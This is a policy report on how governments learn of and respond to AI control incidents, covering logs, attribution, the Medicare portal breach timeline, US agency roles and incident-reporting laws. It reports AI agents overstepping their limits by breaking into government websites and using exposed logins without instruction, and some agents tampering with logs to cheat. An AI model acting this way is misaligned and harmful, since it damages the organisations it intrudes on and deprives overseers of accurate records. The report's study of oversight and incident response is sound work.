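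Logs also expire, typically after 90 days according to TechRadar. With that limit, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to examine theirs. The Education Department's logs would have been gone for ten days when Transluce wrote to it, and the Canadian national archives' logs for at least three weeks. In the last two cases a foreign web archive had kept a copy of the activity, but agencies cannot count on that. Keeping logs for a year is probably the cheapest improvement available to most agencies.

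Decoys can raise an alarm sooner. A security team plants a fake password or file that no legitimate user has reason to touch, and gets an alert when somebody tries it. OpenAI's agents might well have fallen for decoys, since they picked up six exposed Hugging Face logins on May 26 and 14 more on July 10. But human thieves collect exposed passwords too, so an alert does not prove the visitor was an AI agent. Decoys would also have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the model used a public form as any visitor could.

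Incident databases help officials see patterns that no single victim can see, but their totals depend on what the compiler counts. An executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October, but thinks there were probably more than 80 cases. He estimates that about half reached an outside party.

After the report on the German wiki in September 2026, volunteers used open-source intelligence, the systematic search of public material, to look for other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding one new site after another. Within a week, six independent investigations had identified more than 10 further websites that OpenAI's agents had used, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026).

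The agents left traces in unexpected places. Fortune (2026) reports that they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and their queries for FBI crime data appeared in the site's public statistics, along with somebody's access key. Any intelligence agency could have found this material months earlier without secret sources.

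Transluce's work relied on the same kind of luck. Its researchers studied Arquivo.pt and urlquery.net, two services whose public records happened to preserve what the agents had requested. Agents that contacted a website directly would have left evidence only in that website's private logs. Open-source searching is therefore a good way to prove that incidents happened but a poor way to estimate how many there were. It may also become less productive now that developers know where researchers look.

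### Attributing an action to a model

Officials who find suspicious activity need to know whose agent did it before they can ask anyone to stop it. The Education Department case had unusually good clues. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those matched the Google test question. This is strong evidence that the tagged requests had a common source and suggests that the source was OpenAI, but anyone can add such a tag to a web address. OpenAI said in late September that it was still investigating.

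In other cases, Transluce had less evidence. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce could not establish who was behind suspicious activity on sites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An agent that uses an exposed login is even harder to identify, because the victim's records show the login's rightful owner.

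Even a confident match to a company does not identify the model. Researchers can sometimes compare an agent's habits with those of products they can test, but they had no access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Only the developer's records connect an outside request to a particular model version, its instructions, the safeguards that were active and the reasoning it wrote before acting. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish all of these, as well as whether the agent deceived people or cooperated with other copies of itself, and which training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower initial investigation to establish basic facts quickly.

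The developer's records are also not always complete. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the Hugging Face investigation that roughly 1,200 agents were involved and that some tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to cheat. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*. Attribution was easier in the Hugging Face case because the two sides could compare their lists of stolen login details. A government can speed up attribution by collecting exact times, requests and login details from victims early, so that the developer can search its logs for them.

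### Whether public concern brings government attention

In Wasil and colleagues' research scenario, the public is enthusiastic about AI and officials give loss of control a low priority. A more worried public would plausibly lead officials to give it more attention. The months after the Hugging Face attack are a better test of this than an opinion poll, which can measure public worry but not how officials respond to it.

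The threat drew some attention quickly. Lawmakers introduced a bill in July to require kill switches for AI models, though they may have started drafting it before the attack. On August 10, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported former officials' warnings that old systems and contractors could give agents similar ways into government networks. Agents had made their failed attempt on the Education Department almost eight weeks earlier, but the department would not hear of it for more than six more weeks.

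The government website cases drew a sharper response. WSVN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, calling them "another example of a loss of human control". Earlier that month, President Trump had dismissed safety concerns as a "SICK conspiracy". By the end of September he had gathered the heads of the leading AI companies to sign an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". Federal agencies published their guidance on control incidents in October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* reports that the administration also called on companies to report security incidents promptly.

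This sequence supports the claim that visible incidents attract official attention, even from an administration that had played down the risk. It is weaker evidence that public concern caused that attention, because officials had their own reasons to react once agents had reached government websites, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slowdown at the same time. The agreement and the October guidance also let companies decide how far to comply, so the attention had produced little that a government could enforce.

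Publicity had a clearer effect on detection, as one public disclosure prompted two companies to search records they already held. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day when it found signs of trouble. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* traces the discovery of the government cases to the review that began that month. OpenAI's review after the attack turned up the Census Bureau and SEC cases. Government agencies could also search their own logs whenever a new case becomes public, if they start before the logs expire.

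## Getting a warning to officials who can act

After a company, a victim or a researcher reports a threat, an official has to read the report, check it and pass it to someone with the authority to act. Governments largely control this part of the delay. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the prime minister's office heard about it 93 days later.

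### The Medicare portal case

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which the government gave parliament in November.

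OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

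| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Days | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | June 18 to August 11 | 54 | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | August 11 to September 10 | 30 | OpenAI's |
| Nobody at Services Australia had opened the email | September 10 to 11 | 1½ | Government's |
| The agency was checking the report | September 11 to 15 | 3½ | Government's |
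| The news was on its way to the prime minister's office | September 15 to 19 | 4 | Government's |

The first two rows mix American and Australian dates, as most accounts do. The agent got in on June 19 Australian time, so the usual figure of 84 days before notice should be about 83. Either way, OpenAI was responsible for roughly 90% of the delay. But the government's nine days would have used almost a third of a 30-day window.

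OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff check the inbox once a day, and they did not notice the message until Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday. Analysts worked overnight, and the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted the agency could manage the inbox better and said the inbox attracts hoaxes.

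The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency sensibly treated it as one, confirming the flaw and starting to fix it. But the email also revealed that a developer's agent had broken into a government system without being instructed to, which was a matter for other officials. Australia's AI Safety Institute, its National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only after nine days.

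OpenAI had faster ways to reach the government. Stone reports that the company had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm with four registered lobbyists. Stone also reports that its representatives had previously arranged announcements with ministers' offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government heard of the breach. Marles said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

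### What OpenAI and the government said afterwards

OpenAI said it found the breach while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This helps explain the first 54 days, but not the 30 that followed. OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on its slowest reporting track, which would explain why the September 16 reports left out the breach. But the framework was published six days after the email and governs public reports, so it does little to explain the delay in telling the victim privately.

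OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in place of Altman at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat. According to *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (Infobae, 2026), he conceded that OpenAI's response had not been good enough. He said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, and Kwon credited the monitoring for this much quicker warning.

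The Medicare report took five days to get from a public inbox to the national cyber centre, more than twice as long as OpenAI took to notify New South Wales. If other warnings arrive as quickly as OpenAI's, most of the delay will come from the government's own handling.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a rapid review of how the government had handled the breach, and on November 10 he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. They include considering mandatory, time-limited incident reporting and exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders don't know what it concluded about the nine days. Services Australia, whose handling was in question, also took part in the review.

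The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then the prime minister had publicly condemned the breach. An investigation might have found no offence, but the case shows that an agency can learn of an event from the news and still wait for a formal referral. Whoever coordinates the response should record which agencies have heard about the event and which have received the formal notice they need to act.

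### Receiving a report and checking it

An agency that handles warnings must decide who receives them, how they check them, who judges whether a warning is serious, and whom they tell next. Even a specialist agency can fail at the first step. In 2026 a researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code, found access keys belonging to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a public repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine emails about the keys went unanswered. The researcher also tried a contractor and a CISA platform meant for flaws in other organisations' products. CISA learned of the problem on May 15, when a journalist asked about it.

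The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". It then lost more time because it had no plan for that kind of incident and had to write one during the response. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge security reports, ideally within two or three business days, and to keep them separate from customer support. That may be reasonable for ordinary software flaws but slow for an AI emergency. Three business days from a Thursday is the following Tuesday, and by then Services Australia had already confirmed the Medicare flaw.

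A report about an AI agent can be harder to check than a report of a server flaw. Services Australia could test its own portal, but an agent may behave differently each time, so investigators may not be able to reproduce what it did. Participants in a NIST workshop noted this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agency that escalates only what it can reproduce would probably dismiss some genuine warnings. To check them, it needs the developer's logs, or at least someone at the company who can confirm what the logs contain.

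The next difficulty is deciding what counts as serious. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, says that officials miss threats if the definition is too narrow and create unnecessary work if it is too broad. A complicated definition also slows officials down when they have to decide whether an event qualifies.

The proposal would have developers write a "national security case" before they release an advanced system to the public. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. For example, if a developer has claimed that its model cannot get out of its test environment, an escape would be an incident even if it did no damage.

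### Recognising a threat that looks like progress

This approach could be especially useful for automated AI research, the danger that Wasil and colleagues worry a senior official might not recognise. Suppose an employee tells a government cyber desk that a model now does research ten times as fast as before. An analyst looks for a software flaw, a victim or stolen data and finds none. The report describes a successful company, so the analyst closes it. The warning never reaches anyone with authority, even though everyone followed the procedure.

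American definitions leave room for this mistake. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) counts only uninstructed actions as control incidents, so a model that rapidly improves its successors because its developer asked it to would not qualify.

A 2026 executive order has a related gap. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order could therefore miss a model that is far ahead in AI research but unremarkable at hacking, though the two abilities probably go together fairly often because both rely on skill with code.

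Officials respond faster to dangers they already understand. On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices. Banks have defended themselves against hackers for decades, so nobody had to explain to Bessent why an AI system that was better at hacking mattered. No industry has similar experience with AI systems that speed up their own development.

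A government's senior officials may also be aware of a threat while the staff who read incoming messages are not. By September 10, OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack had been public for seven weeks and Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but Services Australia was still checking its inbox once a day.

Under the Apollo proposal, officials would not have to work out the importance of a research result on their own. If a developer had claimed that its model could not replace its research staff, evidence to the contrary would count as an incident. But developers would provide the cases containing such claims before public release, and the first signs would probably come earlier, from a model deployed internally. A developer could also avoid making any claim about research. Governments would therefore need to request the cases earlier and specify some of the claims themselves.

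An employee can make a warning about a model's research ability easier to recognise by including a consequence and a deadline. "The model is excellent at research" sounds like an advertisement. The employee could instead write that the model makes research ten times faster, so work planned for the next year would take about five weeks. An official can compare that with the time needed to finish the safeguards.

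### Who is responsible in the United States

Washington has several places to send a warning. Horizon describes how the executive order and a companion national security memorandum divided the work:

| Body | What it does | Limit on its role |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements | The order only requires others to consult its parent agency, NIST |
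| NSA and its AI security centre | Designates covered models; helps companies protect their systems | The centre works with willing companies |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Defends civilian government networks; advises critical industries | Its binding directives apply to federal agencies |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps run the classified test | It is new to AI security |
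| FBI, in the Justice Department | Investigates intrusions and enforces computer-crime law | It handles suspected crimes |

A break-in like the one in Australia could concern all five. CISA would treat it as an attack on a government network and the FBI as a possible crime. CAISI and the NSA's centre would want to know why the agent had ignored its limits, and the Treasury's clearinghouse might need to warn others who used the same software. Someone would still have to decide whether the event was an emergency.

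The order does not make clear who that is. It gives no role to the National Security Council, which traditionally coordinates such decisions, although the national security adviser reviews some work under the memorandum. Horizon describes the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a central figure and warns that influence there is informal and can shift quickly.

Responsibility for testing is also unsettled. Some companies, including OpenAI, wanted a civilian agency rather than an intelligence agency to evaluate models. CAISI has agreements with developers and experience testing their models, while the NSA has classified knowledge and the power to designate. A worrying result at one agency might not reach the other unless they have agreed in advance what to share.

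The administration has since added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, and the Justice Department has its own task force. A body close to the president could resolve disagreements between agencies if reports reach it. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists Clayton's force among the places developers should send incident reports under the October guidance.

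The warning may also not go to the office that can act on it. The Commerce Department, with support from its export-control bureau, used export rules to restrict foreign access to one advanced model, though neither presidential document had given the bureau a task. A list of people to notify should therefore include the lawyers and officials who can use existing powers, even if they know little about AI.

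### The October 2026 Key Practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published the Key Practices on October 16. They wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. All ten practices are voluntary:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
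| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit the damage and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

The agencies advise developers to prepare by deciding what counts as an incident and how severe it is, running drills, and opening a channel for outsiders to report problems. These steps would help a warning reach officials. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that finds a way onto the internet but stops before using it would probably qualify.

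National Law Review gives the fullest account of the reporting stage. Under practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including organisations the agents used only to reach somebody else. It should then give their security staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agents did. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have received the evidence with the first notice, or soon after, instead of an offer to provide it.

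Under practice 9, a developer first meets its legal obligations, such as reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA and informing law enforcement. It then voluntarily sends AI-specific information about incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. This second report should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and any system it compromised. OpenAI's email to Services Australia mostly described a flaw in the server. A report that followed practice 9 would also have explained why an agent asked to look up spending figures had attacked the server.

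Some control incidents may be reported only voluntarily. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery, which need not involve hacking. If no other law requires a report, the developer can decide whether to tell CAISSI.

Under Practice 10, developers should share details publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Each developer sets its own severity criteria under the guidance, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until the agencies agree on a scale, two companies may describe similar incidents very differently, and an official reading both reports will have to judge the severity from the facts. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for common reporting formats, which would make the reports easier to compare.

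The system is also built around American agencies. If an AI agent attacked a foreign agency's website, that agency would count as an affected party under practice 8, and the rest of its government would depend on it to pass the news on. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation must happen early enough for countries to coordinate containment, and notes that current approaches vary widely.

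TechRadar mainly criticises the guidance for giving victims little help. None of the organisations hit by agents in the recent incidents was training or testing one at the time. The guidance tells developers to revoke the login details they control, so victims have to find and cancel any others themselves. The article advises victims to search for anything an agent left behind, such as published software or notes for other agents, and to report the intrusion themselves to CISA and the police.

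The author's security company could benefit from more demand for such work, but the criticism is fair. Practice 8 usefully gives victims evidence that only the developer has, but it doesn't tell a hospital or police department what to do on the first day. NIST's planned update of its main incident-response guide may provide some help. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part would cover harm from misuse or malfunction.

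### One point of contact or several

SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that a company should send one complete report of a cyber incident to CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies that need it. The company could then spend its time containing the attack instead of answering several agencies with different forms and deadlines. CISA could also combine reports from different victims and spot a campaign that none of them could see alone.

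If people send warnings to only one office and it overlooks 20% of the genuine ones, those warnings are lost. If they send each warning to two offices and each independently overlooks 20%, both will miss only 4%. But their mistakes are rarely independent. Both offices may lack anyone who understands AI research, or each may assume that the other is dealing with the report, in which case the second office adds little.

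One well-publicised address, staffed day and night, that automatically copies each report to the other agencies when it arrives would probably work best. The reporter would send one message, and no single analyst could hold it up. An agency that forwards reports only after its own review can delay everyone else, as Services Australia did for four days.

Employees who report their own company need a separate route, because CAISI and the NSA's centre rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. A whistleblower might reasonably fear that an official there would call the company before protecting the source.

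### Early warnings and complete reports

A full report can take months. The Apollo proposal would have developers notify the government immediately, and at most 24 hours after they discover an incident. Many early reports would be incomplete and some would be wrong, so the government needs a way to decide which to check at once. A rough rule is to check a report immediately if

chance that it is genuine × loss avoided by acting early > cost of checking

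If a check costs $10,000 and a prompt response would avoid $10 million in losses, a report is worth checking if the chance that it is genuine is above 1 in 1,000. But officials may not know the cost. When Stone asked how much staff time and outside help the Australian response had used, nobody could tell him.

The rule also works only if someone is free to check reports. An office that can check 10 reports a day and receives 50 adds 40 to its backlog every day, so it has to rank them, and the source is a good first criterion. OpenAI's email came from its security team and offered a briefing and evidence, which made it much more promising than an anonymous tip. Staff worried about hoaxes could have called the company to ask whether the email was real.

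Services Australia checked the report before telling the cyber centre, but it could have done both at once. If it had forwarded the email on Friday afternoon, marked as unverified, the centre would have had the whole weekend to help. If the report had turned out to be false, some analysts would have lost part of their weekend. Ministers could still have waited for confirmation, since they had little to decide until then.

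An unconfirmed report should be enough for officials to take steps that are easy to undo. They can find out whether the agent is still running, ask the developer to keep its logs, and warn other agencies to check theirs. They need better evidence before ordering a company to shut something down.

Companies may still wait for certainty before reporting a problem if regulators could use an early admission against them. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI proposed a partial solution in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Under the proposal, regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but they could still investigate and penalise the company on evidence they found themselves.

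## Having the legal power to demand information and intervene

After checking a warning, officials can ask the developer for its logs or ask it to switch a system off. If the company refuses, they need a law that lets them force it to comply, and most governments have only part of the authority they would want. California can require a developer to report certain incidents but cannot order it to stop a model. In June 2026 the US federal government got two of Anthropic's newest models taken offline within hours, although no federal law required the company to report problems with them.

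### Four separate powers

The powers a government might hold over a developer fall into four groups:

- **Reports:** it can require the company to disclose certain events or test results.
- **Inspection:** it can examine records and premises, or test the model itself.
- **Orders:** it can make the company change, restrict or halt a system.
- **Penalties:** it can punish the company afterwards.

These powers affect different parts of the delay described at the start. A reporting duty shortens the time between the developer discovering a problem and the government first hearing about it. Inspectors may notice a problem that the developer has missed, and they can check a report faster than an outsider could. A power to give orders shortens the last step, between the government's decision and its effect. Penalties come too late to shorten the delay, but a company that expects them may obey the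 other rules more carefully.

An agency generally has only the powers that a legislature has given it, and having one power doesn't give it the others. A reporting duty covers only the events that the law defines, so officials can't use it to inspect a company that has had none. An inspector may have the right to watch a dangerous experiment but not to stop it. An agency that can halt a model but receives no reports has to learn of the danger from someone else. That happened in June, when the government acted after another US company raised the alarm, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A court can punish a company only for breaking a rule that already existed.

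The police can obtain a warrant for a developer's logs, but only if they already have grounds to suspect a crime. This makes a warrant a poor way to find out whether anything is wrong.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Internal deployment | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No general duty on developers | None; voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's AI centre | No duty | No general power; export controls can restrict foreign access |
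| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Covered; risk summaries every three months | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Covered; risk summaries every three months | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027, some duties from 2028) | Same definition | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Covered; quarterly risk summaries | None |
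| European Union, AI Act | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Uncertain for models never put on the market | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI | None | No duty | Emergency regulations only |
| Australia | No duty specific to AI; operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents | 12 or 72 hours, to the national cyber agency | Only if the developer runs such infrastructure | Directions to operators of critical infrastructure |
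| China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators, to the authorities | Rules on generative AI cover services to the public; general cyber rules may still apply | Regulators can order a public service suspended |

The three American states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that threaten life, with the report going to whichever authority suits the danger.

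### What the American state laws cover

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two states largely copied it. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

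1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

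The first three kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have happened already. In Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, a foreign state could hold the stolen weights for months without the law requiring a report, because nobody has yet been hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. The clause on deception is therefore the only one likely to give a government early warning. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone, at first the developer, must judge how much the episode reveals about the risk of a catastrophe.

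New York's deadline for reporting an incident is better than California's because it is shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days, and can start earlier. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company can't wait for its investigation to end. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after noticing it. If these laws had covered that breach, the report would have been due 15 days sooner under California's deadline and 27 days sooner under New York's.

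California and New York learn what is happening inside a company mainly from summaries of the risks from internal use, which developers must submit every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but one in New York needs the state's agreement. Three months is a long interval if AI is speeding up research. If it has made research ten times as fast, a developer could make two and a half years of ordinary progress between summaries.

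California has no routine way to find out whether a summary is accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois has gone further. Its governor signed the state's law in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

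Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the terms of the state's yearly audit. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on company premises. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which is narrower than checking whether its newest model is safe, and a yearly audit is far too slow for an emergency. But an auditor could discover that a company has been leaving incidents out of its reports, which no California official can do.

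New York's law includes a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and three contacts, but does not cover the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. In an emergency, the three contacts may be more useful than the penalty. The responsible office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident, so New York may be able to improve incident reporting without a new statute.

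Ordinary penalties are small too. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after lawmakers cut the figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model as capable as any competitor's and face no such penalty for failing to report an incident. It also would not have to give the state summaries of its internal risks.

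One clever feature of the Californian law is that the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, so officials should watch for frameworks that become vaguer with each revision.

A report to a state may not reach the federal government. California's Attorney General or emergency office may forward it, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but neither has to. Congress might also replace the state laws. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some of them. If such a law removed the state reporting duties before a federal one existed, the United States would have no reporting law specific to advanced models.

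### The European Commission's powers

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has all four powers over general-purpose models in a single law, the AI Act. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. That threshold is a tenth of the American states'. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

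Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, it can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, through ordinary access or with its source code, when the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk
- request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring such a request

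For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. Besides the 2, 10 and 15 day deadlines mentioned earlier, it gives companies 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the model copying its own weights out of the company. A developer that hasn't signed still has to report without undue delay, but it can dispute what counts as undue.

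The EU AI Act has two weaknesses in an emergency. The smaller is that it sets no timetable for moving from an evaluation to a recall, and a company may contest each step. The larger is that the Commission's powers apply to models on the European market. A recital (an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own) excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product and don't affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission could argue that a research model which builds the company's next product is essential to it, or that a break-in affects Europeans' rights. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, officials can't count on the Act to reach an unreleased model. Recalling a product also does little about copies running in the developer's own data centre.

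### From the 2023 order to the White House accord

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US federal government on how they trained their most powerful models, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure supplies for national defence. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, which the states later copied. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked the order on his first day, according to Mondaq.

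An executive order is quick to make and as quick to undo. A statute would have obliged the new president to persuade Congress.

For almost a year and a half, the administration relied on companies' cooperation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, warned that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose from openness. It recommended that officials draft a plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing in case they needed one.

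AI models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves led the administration to change its position somewhat. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

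The period ends when the model is released outside the company, so a developer could fully comply with the framework while using the model internally for months beforehand. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the final text rules this out. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

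Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the security agencies. It directs them to adopt AI quickly and to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, but it imposes no reporting duty on developers. Its definition of AI incident response concerns systems that perform badly or lose data, so it poorly fits an agent that works perfectly and breaks into somebody else's computer.

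The memorandum relies on commercial leverage. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with its policies, with waivers of up to a year. Losing contracts can hurt a company that sells to the government, but it doesn't stop a model from running, and a repeated pattern takes time to establish. Under another clause, agencies are to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to keep suppliers from cutting off soldiers during a war, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model and wants to shut down every copy might need permission for some of them. Someone in government should be available at any hour to give it.

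On September 29, 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce the accord itself in court, but it might gain some legal force indirectly, because a developer that wrote the promised auditor into its California safety framework could be fined for dropping the auditor later. The Key Practices of October, described in the previous section, are also voluntary. Three years after the first order, federal officials have more offices and procedures for receiving warnings about advanced models, but less legal power to require companies to provide them.

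### The export-control directive of June 2026

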